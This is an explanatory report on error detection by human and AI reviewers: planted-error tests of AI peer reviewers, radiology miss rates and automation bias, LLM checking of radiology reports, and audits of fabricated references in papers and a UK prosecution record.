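Researchers have recently run similar tests on AI reviewers, which are language models asked to find errors in a text. The best AI reviewers scored well above the *BMJ* reviewers, though the planted errors differ too much for a direct comparison.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, so that errors were about as sparse as in a real paper. There were four types:

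- general errors, such as a typo or an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper
- numerical errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100
- mathematical errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus
- citation errors, which misreport what a cited paper found.

The evidence of the first three types of error is mostly in the text, but to detect a citation error, a reviewer has to know the cited paper or look it up. The results for four of the systems on the astrophysics papers reflect this difference.

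| AI reviewer | General | Numerical | Mathematical | Citation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 80% | 76% | 18% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 79% | 55% | 21% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 56% | 91% | 71% | 27% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 82% | 80% | 74% | 47% | 71% |

The figures for single error types are uncertain by about 8 to 18 points either way. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with programs that recalculate results and retrieve cited papers. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found the most errors overall, 81%, and Skepthical found 77%, a difference that chance could explain.

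The second and third rows show what tools add to reading. Claude could use the tools to run code and open files, which let it recalculate numbers. This raised its detection rate for numerical and mathematical errors, but not for general ones. Recalculation is an external check, even when the model that read the text does it.

When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems unaltered papers, most had false-positive rates below 10%, and most of the false positives were comments on mathematics. The choice of model made the largest difference in the tests. With a one-sentence request to write a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, Claude found 53% and Gemini 37%, but GPT-5.5 still found only 61%. Two small open models trained specifically on peer reviews found less than 3%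 of the errors in either field. Companies have since released stronger general models, so the best current reviewers may find more.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again did best, finding 71 of them at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. Litvak had first tried basic mistakes, but the models quickly found so many that their scores could no longer separate them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, and the errors that none of the systems found were all omissions. Because the errors were chosen to be difficult, the same model would probably find more than 71% of ordinary slips.

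Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found those 71 errors by making 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. The original papers had flaws of their own, so many of the other comments may be right, but someone has to check them all. In general, the systems that found more errors also made more comments.

### Prompts, contradictions and natural errors

Two older models found more errors when the prompt told them what to check. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026) compared two prompts on Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, the older open models whose shared blind spots are described above. When simply asked for a review, they found 12.1% of the planted errors and none of the reversed trends. They found 22.2% of the errors when the prompt also told them to compare the numbers in the abstract with those in the results and to check claims about figures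 against the images. This suggests that a general request for a review may not lead a model to compare one part of a text with another.

The two models made errors of their own. About half of the reviews they wrote from the text alone described figures they had not received. When they did receive the figures, they gave the papers higher scores and found fewer errors.

In October 2026, Teo, Yamada and colleagues reported a larger test in *Beyond Imitation*, on whether review systems notice contradictions between distant parts of a paper. They used one model to map how each paper's claims depended on one another, and another to rewrite a passage so that it contradicted the original. This produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction. The best system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, mentioned the contradiction in 28% of its reviews. When it reviewed each paper four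 times, at least one of the four reviews mentioned the contradiction for 41% of the papers.

Success depended heavily on where the contradiction was. Four reviews caught 73% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims, but only 27% of those three steps away from a main claim, which often concerned experimental details. This may be partly because the model was told to pick out a few points for its review, so it could have noticed a minor contradiction and left it out, as a human reviewer might. Some alterations may also have left little to notice. One changed the number of steps in a procedure from two to five, and if a paper gives that number only once, nothing else in the text conflicts with the new value.

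Claude Sonnet 4 also caught more contradictions when the system made it outline the paper and then take detailed notes before writing its review. It caught 28% in a single review this way, compared with 16% when asked for a review straight away. Teo and colleagues used another model to judge whether a review had mentioned the contradiction. In a trial, that model recognised about 87% of genuine detections, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

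Real errors were harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues gave the same system 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn after admitting a mistake. Its review raised a problem similar to the admitted one in 26% of cases, and exactly the same problem in 16%. Most of the papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, outside the fields the system was designed for, and some of the withdrawal notes were too vague to match with confidence. Even so, the result suggests that an AI reviewer that finds most planted errors may not find most real ones.

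### When a second AI reviewer helps

Several AI reviewers together find more errors than one does. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93. Refine.ink, a commercial service that costs about $50 a paper, found only 57 by itself, but it caught more of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did.

The extra detections come with more comments to sort. The 11 configurations of models and services that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, an average of 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but sorting them would still take a person longer than reading most papers.

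*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many planted errors AI reviewers found in AI-written work. The test used 30 Korean pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), with five errors planted in each. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7%. The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22 points.

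The mixed pair may have found more errors than two copies of the other model simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where every review had succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports adding a strong second reviewer, but it doesn't settle how much it matters that the second reviewer is a different model.

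The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the roughly 96 expected if they had missed errors independently. Both tend to fail on difficult cases, as programs written by separate teams do.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's results. Claude found 56 errors in its first round of reviews, which Song's main comparison used, but only 37 and 29 in the next two. A program matched comments to the planted errors, partly by comparing line numbers and keywords. Most of Claude's first-round reviews were in English, but the program compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

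Results differ on whether running the same model again finds more errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors. Teo and colleagues' system found more contradictions with each extra review, up to the six they tried. The amount of random variation in a model's answers may explain the difference, since a model that gives almost the same answer every time will find little new on a second run. Litvak suggests further exploring the setting that controls this variation.

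Where the second review takes place can matter too. In Song's study, Claude scored lower when asked to review its own work a second time in the same conversation than when it reviewed the work once in a new conversation. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that matched a planted error. Song compared nine methods with the single review in a new conversation, and only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from it.

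A different model can introduce its own mistakes when it reviews a text. Song classified about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms as caused by the reviewer's own assumptions. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly flagged a tool or feature mentioned in the text as nonexistent, perhaps because its training data did not include it. A person who accepted such a correction without looking up the tool would have added an error to a correct draft.

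## What radiology shows about missing evidence in plain view

Radiologists miss some of the evidence that is visible in the images they read. Because hospitals keep these images, researchers since the 1940s have been able to measure how much trained readers overlook by having other radiologists reread them.

### Why the error rate is given as both 4% and 30%

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives two error rates from the work of the radiologist Leonard Berlin, 3–5% in day-to-day practice and about 30% in studies that look back at past images. They differ mainly because the daily rate is a share of all examinations, most of which are normal, while the 30% is a share of the abnormal ones only.

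In 1959, Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist, explained the difference between a reader's overall error rate and miss rate with an imaginary series of 100 X-rays, 10 showing disease and 90 normal. A reader misses three of the 10 and wrongly reports disease in two of the 90. The overall error rate is 5%, but the reader has missed 30% of the films that show disease. The detection rate is 70% and the false alarm rate about 2%.

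The same thing happens with real data. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* covers 1,006 X-rays, of which 41% were abnormal. Readers missed 67 findings. If no X-ray had more than one missed finding, they missed something on 6.7% of all the X-rays and about 16% of the abnormal ones. The gap between these percentages is much larger in a screening programme, where nearly everyone is healthy.

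The 30% figure goes back to tuberculosis screening. According to Lysen's *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023), the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of chest X-ray was best for screening large numbers of people. The results, published in 1947, showed that no kind was better than the others, but doctors were alarmed that the five readers often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier readings. Garland confirmed this disagreement in 1949 and spent the next decade collecting similar results.

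Later authors disagree on what Garland's figure measured. Lysen and *Let us talk about mistakes* give about 30% as the rate at which readers disagreed with each other, and 20% or 21% as the rate at which they disagreed with themselves. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives 33% as the error rate on abnormal films, judged against a group of experts. These are different quantities, because two readers can disagree when one raises a false alarm and agree when both miss the same tumour.

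The daily figure comes from later work. University of Texas researchers reviewed readings from six community hospitals and found errors in 4.4% on average. A test of Radpeer, a system in which radiologists score one another's past reports, covered more than 20,000 examinations and found errors in 3% to 3.5%. According to *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes* (Shore, 2007), Berlin arrived at an average of 3.5–4% from studies like these.

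The denominator probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In routine peer review, the second radiologist can usually see the first one's report, and if both overlook a finding, nobody records an error. Brady describes a stricter test from 2010, in which three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report 26% of the time and with their own earlier report 32% of the time.

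Hindsight, by contrast, makes missed signs look easier to spot. Brady also cites a study of women whose breast cancer was found on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). Radiologists who reviewed the women's earlier mammograms saw signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did. An auditor who already knows that a report was wrong will likewise tend to think the error was obvious.

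### Looking at a finding without seeing it

A radiologist can miss a lung nodule, a small round growth, by never looking at it, by looking straight at it without picking it out, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* summarises how Kundel and Nodine separated these cases by tracking radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays. They counted a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it settled there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer.

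About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So in roughly 70% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. The distinction between recognition and decision errors is inferred from how long the radiologist looked, and a long gaze does not prove that the radiologist noticed anything.

The proportions also depend on the task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that the three kinds have traditionally been thought to be about equally common across bone, breast and lung images. Modern scans consist of many thin slices, which keep structures from overlapping. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses in lung CT. In a virtual flight through the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none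 were search errors. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, likewise concludes that failing to look at a lesion was rarely the reason readers missed it.

Requiring reviewers to look at every page guards only against search errors, because people can look at something conspicuous and not notice it when they are looking for something else. Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of a lung CT scan, and 83% of the radiologists failed to see it.

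Hospital auditors use broader categories. Brady puts perceptual errors, where the radiologist did not identify a visible abnormality, at 60–80% of the total, and cognitive errors, where they identified it but misjudged it, at 20–40%. These shares aren't directly comparable with Kundel and Nodine's, because when a shadow is missing from a report, an auditor can't tell whether the radiologist noticed and dismissed it or never noticed it.

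### Why finding one abnormality can hide another

*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a mass there, which proved to be cancer. A later CT scan found a second cancer in her left breast, and when radiologists looked at the mammogram again, they saw a sign of it that had been missed. Radiologists call this tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one "satisfaction of search". Brady reports that Kim and Mansfield attributed 22% of 1,269 errors to it. Those errors came from problem-case conferences at a US Army medical centre, so they are not a random sample.

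Satisfaction of search is hard to measure fairly because, when an image has two abnormalities, people generally find the easier one first. The remaining one would therefore have a lower detection rate even if finding the first had no effect on the rest of the search. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* argues that the usual analysis can exaggerate satisfaction of search for this reason. It cites a radiology experiment in which the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed all the cases.

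Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, avoided the problem by using simulated breasts. For each image with two lesions, they made two otherwise identical copies with one lesion each. They could then compare how often people found a lesion after finding the other one with how often people found the same lesion when it was alone. The participants were 34 people with experience of breast imaging, mostly radiologists and trainees, and 42 students with no such experience.

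They found 52.2% of the lesions that appeared alone and 29.6% of those that remained after they had found another. Experience made no significant difference to either figure. This may reflect the task more than radiologists' skill, since participants could not zoom in or adjust the contrast, and both groups often clicked on places with no lesion. The 23-point drop is better evidence than the detection rates, because the matched images rule out the simplest alternative explanation.

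*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews several proposed causes. The oldest idea is that people feel satisfied and stop too soon. An early study found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, which is evidence against this idea. But people who search for less time after their first find are more likely to miss the second, which supports it. *Satisfaction of search*, an experiment published in August 2026, also linked missed second targets to stopping early.

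Another explanation is that finding one target prepares people to see more of the same type. In the simulated mammograms, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type as the first but only 18.9% of those of a different type. Experienced readers found about 29% and 30%, respectively, so this explanation does not seem to fit them. The first find may also take up attention and memory. In a laboratory search for letters, people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared once they found it.

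This suggests that someone reviewing an AI draft could find one error and then miss others, even obvious ones. A reviewer who has caught a wrong total may feel finished, or may keep looking for wrong totals and overlook a missing result. Correcting each error before reading on might help, as removing the first target did in the letter search, but that result may not carry over to reviewing prose.

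### How rarity raises the miss rate

Screening radiologists may read a hundred or more normal mammograms for each one with cancer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this rarity matters. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

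The two readings differed not only in how rare cancer was but also in setting, since one was ordinary clinical work and the other was openly a test. Still, the gap between them is much clearer than the one in Ahr's proofreading experiment, and the readers were experts doing their own job. When nearly every suspicious shadow turns out to be harmless, readers have good reason to demand stronger evidence before they call one cancer, but this makes them miss some real cancers.

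The same could happen as AI drafts improve. Suppose the errors in a batch of drafts fall from 100 to 10, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%. Reviewers would then miss three errors instead of 12, so the drafts would still be safer. But a manager who assumed the miss rate was still 12% would expect only about one error to remain.

### When a machine gives its opinion first

Earlier opinions could sway radiologists long before AI. In Kim and Mansfield's collection, 6% of the errors came from uncritically accepting a previous report. Automation bias is the same weakness towards a machine, where people accept its suggestion without checking it or despite their own evidence.

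In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that moderately experienced readers were correct 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, little better than the inexperienced ones. The wrong suggestions did not change the evidence in the mammograms, yet most of the ratings given after them were wrong at every level of experience.

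These figures compare readers' results when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. They include no results without AI, so they can't show whether the AI helped or harmed overall. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the test, far more often than a useful product would be. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and readers behaved the same way, inexperienced readers would be right about 77% of the time and very experienced ones about 80%. But readers might check a reliable system even less, which would make each error more likely to get through.

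In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

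The experienced readers may have resisted here, but not in Dratsch's experiment, because a mark on a scan shows them exactly where to look, while a rating for a whole mammogram gives them nothing specific to inspect. With so few readers, the difference could also be due to chance. Similarly, a model that writes text can give the reviewer something to check by pointing to the passage behind a claim instead of reporting only its confidence.

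Advice from language models can cause similar problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in how to use AI. Sánchez treats this trial and the mammography experiment as signals that need confirming, because each rests on a single study or a limited design.

In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw a model's risk estimate with a written interpretation of the case. The researchers recorded automation bias whenever a trainee gave the same wrong answer as the model. This can overcount automation bias, since a trainee might have made the same mistake without the model.

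Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Giving a person the final say over a model's output therefore doesn't guarantee that the better of the two judgements is used.

In screening, where researchers have tested AI on real patients, its benefits have outweighed its drawbacks. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Of the cancers found at screening or before the next round, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% and standard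 reading caught 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms. Some of the cancers found later may not have been visible at screening, so the readers did not necessarily miss all of the remainder.

Sánchez also cites one before-and-after study that suggests a longer-term harm. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopy, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of their unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before.

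### Checking the report without the image

A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes what the image shows, and an impression, which states the conclusion. Proofreading the report is a reading check, and comparing it with the image is an external one.

Language models now proofread radiology reports well. In 2024, Gertz and colleagues planted errors in radiology reports, and GPT-4 found 82.7% of them while senior radiologists found 89.3%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as matching human readers. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o found 88% of 397 planted errors. It caught 95% of the numerical errors but only 76% of the discrepancies between findings and impression, which require comparing distant parts of the text.

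Real errors are now available on a larger scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists examine 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital. They found at least one error in 4.6% of them, counting only errors that someone could identify from the text. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior ones had reviewed them in the normal course of work, so most of these errors had apparently survived a human check. (This 4.6% is not another estimate of the daily error rate described earlier, which comes mainly from rereading images.)

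The model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain an error. At a second hospital, with 44,839 reports, its accuracy, averaged over the error categories and correct text, was somewhat lower at 94%. Wang and colleagues also gave 300 of the faulty reports to three radiologists who had not seen them. The table shows the share of the 335 errors that each reader found and put in the right category. "Interpretive" errors are contradictions between the findings and the impression, or items that appear in only one. "Factual" errors include wrong sides, wrong words and wrong units.

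| Reader | Interpretive | Factual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 10 years' experience | 62% | 70% | 67% |
| Radiologist, 6 years | 58% | 49% | 53% |
| Radiologist, 3 years | 51% | 41% | 45% |
| Qwen3 | 94% | 97% | 96% |

The radiologists may have noticed more errors than this, because an error they put in the wrong category counted as a miss. They took about a minute per report, and the model took six seconds. The two less experienced radiologists did worse on factual errors than on interpretive ones, although spotting a wrong unit or a stray word takes less medical judgement. Like Shafto's proofreaders, they missed many errors they surely knew enough to recognise.

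When errors are rare, a checker can have a good detection rate and still not be useful, because most of its flags may be false alarms. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a checker that catches 75% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 9% of sound ones. If 5% of reports are faulty, it will flag about 123 in every 1,000, and only 38 of those will contain an error. Yi and colleagues cite a system whose designers raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%, but a radiologist using it would still get about five false alarms for each real error. Qwen3 avoided this problem in Wang's test because it flagged so few sound reports.

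Even perfect proofreading would miss most errors in radiology reports. In Kim and Mansfield's collection, 42% of the errors were visible abnormalities that the radiologist did not report, 22% came from satisfaction of search, and 7% involved abnormalities outside the area of interest. In most of these cases, which together make up about 71% of the total, the report would have read smoothly and been consistent. For example, a radiologist who overlooks a tumour and writes that the lungs are clear will repeat that finding in the impression.

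An error about which side of the body is injured can be just as hard to detect. Suppose a patient has broken the right tibia (shinbone), but the findings and impression both describe a fracture of the left one. The two sections agree, and a left tibia is as likely to break as a right one, so someone reading only the report has no reason to doubt it. If the findings had described the right tibia and the impression the left, the reader could have spotted the contradiction, as with the wrong total in the sample briefing.

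An X-ray order that names the correct leg can reveal that a report consistently names the wrong one, and so can the image if its side marker is correct. Orders for head or chest scans often name no side, so only the image can reveal the error. Wang and colleagues' model received the name of each examination with the report, which might reveal a wrong knee but not a wrong lung. The senior radiologists who decided which reports contained errors had no images either, so they would have passed a report that consistently named the wrong lung. The model's 99% detection rate therefore does not cover such errors.

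Yi and colleagues cite a test of a system that looks for wrong-side errors in radiology reports. On 898 reports, it was 97.4% accurate with the text alone and 98.3% accurate with the images as well. If both figures cover the whole set, adding the images produced about eight more correct results. That small gain suggests that most of the wrong-side errors conflicted with something else in the text. If every report named the wrong side throughout, a checker would need the order or the image to detect the errors.

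## Fabricated references

A reference to an article normally gives its authors, title, journal or conference, and year. It often also has an identifier, most commonly a DOI, which is a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the work. The sample briefing cites "Hallam and Pryce (2019, Journal of Acute Ward Nursing)", in which the authors, year and journal are all invented. Other fabricated references mix invented details with real ones. A reviewer usually has to check an outside source, such as a library database, a publisher's website or a collection of court judgments, to find out whether a cited work exists.

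### Why each part can look right

GPTZero, which sells tools for checking citations and detecting AI-written text, published a list of 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted all 100 alone and by hand, and classified 66 as having nothing in common with any real work and 27 as combining real details with false ones. Ansari notes that the boundary between these groups can be unclear.

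A fabricated reference may name real people. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the references in four large archives of papers. Names in nonexistent references were 22% less likely than others to match a researcher with a publication record. Those that did match belonged to unusually prominent researchers, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. One of Ansari's examples lists nine power systems researchers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but the reference gives a false title, volume and page numbers. A reader who recognizes the names could easily take them as evidence that the reference is genuine.

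Titles follow conventions that a model can imitate. "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras" has an acronym, a method and a task. The reference lists a real 2023 conference on signal processing, but the proceedings contain no such paper.

One reference gives the real title of a paper about testing how language models reason, but lists the wrong authors and places it at EMNLP 2023 instead of ICLR 2024. Both conferences publish such work, so nothing about the false details looks odd.

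Few people can judge by eye whether a paper's identifier is correct. A reference to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" gives a valid number on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, but that number belongs to a paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicks the link and sees a paper may look no further. Ansari recorded an identifier from another paper as the main fault in four of the 100 references and as a secondary fault in 29.

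The parts of a fabricated reference can all look right together. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 18 of the 30 references they checked in a cancer-journal article on a urinary surgery technique were fake. Each fake suited the article's narrow topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024.

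### Fakes that readers can spot

Reviewers can detect a few fabricated references by reading them. One in a NeurIPS paper lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and its link as "to be updated". The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* mentions another by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and an arXiv number that ends in a row of Xs. Ansari recorded such leftover template text, as a main or secondary fault, in only six of the 100 references.

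*HALLMARK*, a test set that ranks faulty citations by how much looking up it takes to detect them, has separate types for placeholder names and future publication years. Its developers sorted 72 documented fake citations from real papers and put none in either type. They classed 40 as entirely invented but realistic.

Other fakes are visible only to particular readers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* mentions that a journal article's reference list credited a nonexistent work to Ivan Oransky, the site's co-founder. Oransky or a close collaborator could reject that reference from memory, but to most other readers it would look like something he might have written. Any of the urologists named in the surgery article could likewise have exposed the references credited to them, but only if the journal had chosen one of them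 as a reviewer.

### How many fakes get into print

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Its program flagged references that it could not confirm through web searches, academic databases or identifiers, and staff then checked whether each flagged reference was real but held in an obscure archive or missing from the databases. They confirmed at least 100 fakes in 51 papers, according to The Decoder, or in 53 papers, according to Ansari, who explains that GPTZero's own page gives both numbers. About 1% of the papers therefore contained a fake, although at least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero was promoting its citation checker at the time, but it listed the references, so anyone can look them up.

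Organisers of the ICLR 2026 conference checked references themselves. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that they rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references.

Topaz and colleagues used a program to distinguish fabricated references from careless errors among millions of references. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, the program compared the reference with the PubMed record under that identifier. When the two differed, the program filtered out likely false alarms, such as informally abbreviated titles, and then searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team called it a reference error if the work existed but had the wrong identifier, and a fabricated reference if the work was in none of the four databases.

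The team classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. That rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to mid-February. The team estimated that 91% of these classifications were correct, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be genuine works.

The audit probably missed far more than that. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) notes that the team did not measure what share of the fakes it caught and that it left out references without a PubMed identifier. There were about 28.5 million of those, and many fakes may be among them because an invented article has no identifier of its own. The audit also could not show how many of the fakes came from AI, since fraudulent paper mills or deliberate misconduct could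 also have produced them.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of fabricated references without deciding whether any individual reference was fake. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, and looked for the rest in Google Scholar. Some references always remained unmatched because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. This share was steady until late 2022, so they treated it as the baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science. They extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 in the four archives.

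The two estimates are far apart, even for the same archive. An average paper in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample has about 51 references, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fakes per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues counted 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, but they left out references without identifiers, which could explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high, because recent works take time to enter databases and real references to them might be counted as fake. They tested the estimate in several ways and consider it a lower bound.

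Both audits found that fabricated references rose steeply from mid-2024 and were spread thinly over many papers. In *The Lancet*'s data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Spot checks are therefore likely to miss them. If a list of 50 references contains one fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

### Why survival is not a miss rate

Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 papers posted on the biology preprint site bioRxiv with the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints were still there. They estimated that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...*, publishers had taken no action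 on 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit.

Many reviewers never check the reference list, so the 85% of fabricated references that remained after review don't show how many a careful reader would miss. At least three experts missed "Firstname Lastname", most likely because none of them read that line. Ansari concludes that checking citations is not part of a reviewer's standard work at such conferences. The 14.7% that disappeared is not a detection rate either, since authors may have dropped some of those references while revising for other reasons.

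None of these audits asked reviewers to pick out fabricated references from a list that also included real ones, so none measured a detection rate. The reason to expect low rates is that most fabricated references contain nothing a reader could recognise as false without already knowing the literature very well.

### A precedent that did not exist

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of the decision cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 judgment, three times. According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the High Court recorded in October that all sides now agreed that "this decision does not exist".

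Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days after the prosecutor made it. The fake citation came to light only in October, after the service disclosed the record to the child's lawyers. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and did not explain in their judgment how the false citation got into the record. The *Guardian* understands that it came from an AI answer to an internet search.

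The false citation did not change the outcome, because the judges held that the test was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law. The child's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. Even an expert lawyer checking the law in the record would therefore have found little to object to. The case name would not have raised suspicion either, since English courts often use initials to protect a defendant's identity. Searching for the case in a public collection of judgments would have revealed a problem in a minute or two.

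In July, the same service had already admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases of AI hallucination by late October.

### How to look up a reference

The simplest check is whether the identifier exists. This catches invented DOIs but little else. *HALLMARK* reports that checking DOIs alone caught 21.8% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the genuine ones. The fake reference "Attention Is All You Want" passes because it copies every detail except the title from "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The reference to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" also passes, because its arXiv number belongs to a real paper. A missing DOI doesn't show that a reference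 is fake, since more than half of the genuine references in *HALLMARK* have none.

A stronger check compares the title, authors, venue and year with the record that the identifier leads to. This exposes borrowed identifiers, as well as real papers credited to the wrong people or the wrong conference. Some differences are innocent, since authors may post a paper one year and publish it the next under a slightly different list of names, and databases record accents and name order differently. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test set and checking system for references, therefore requires titles to match strictly but allows some variation in names, venues and years.

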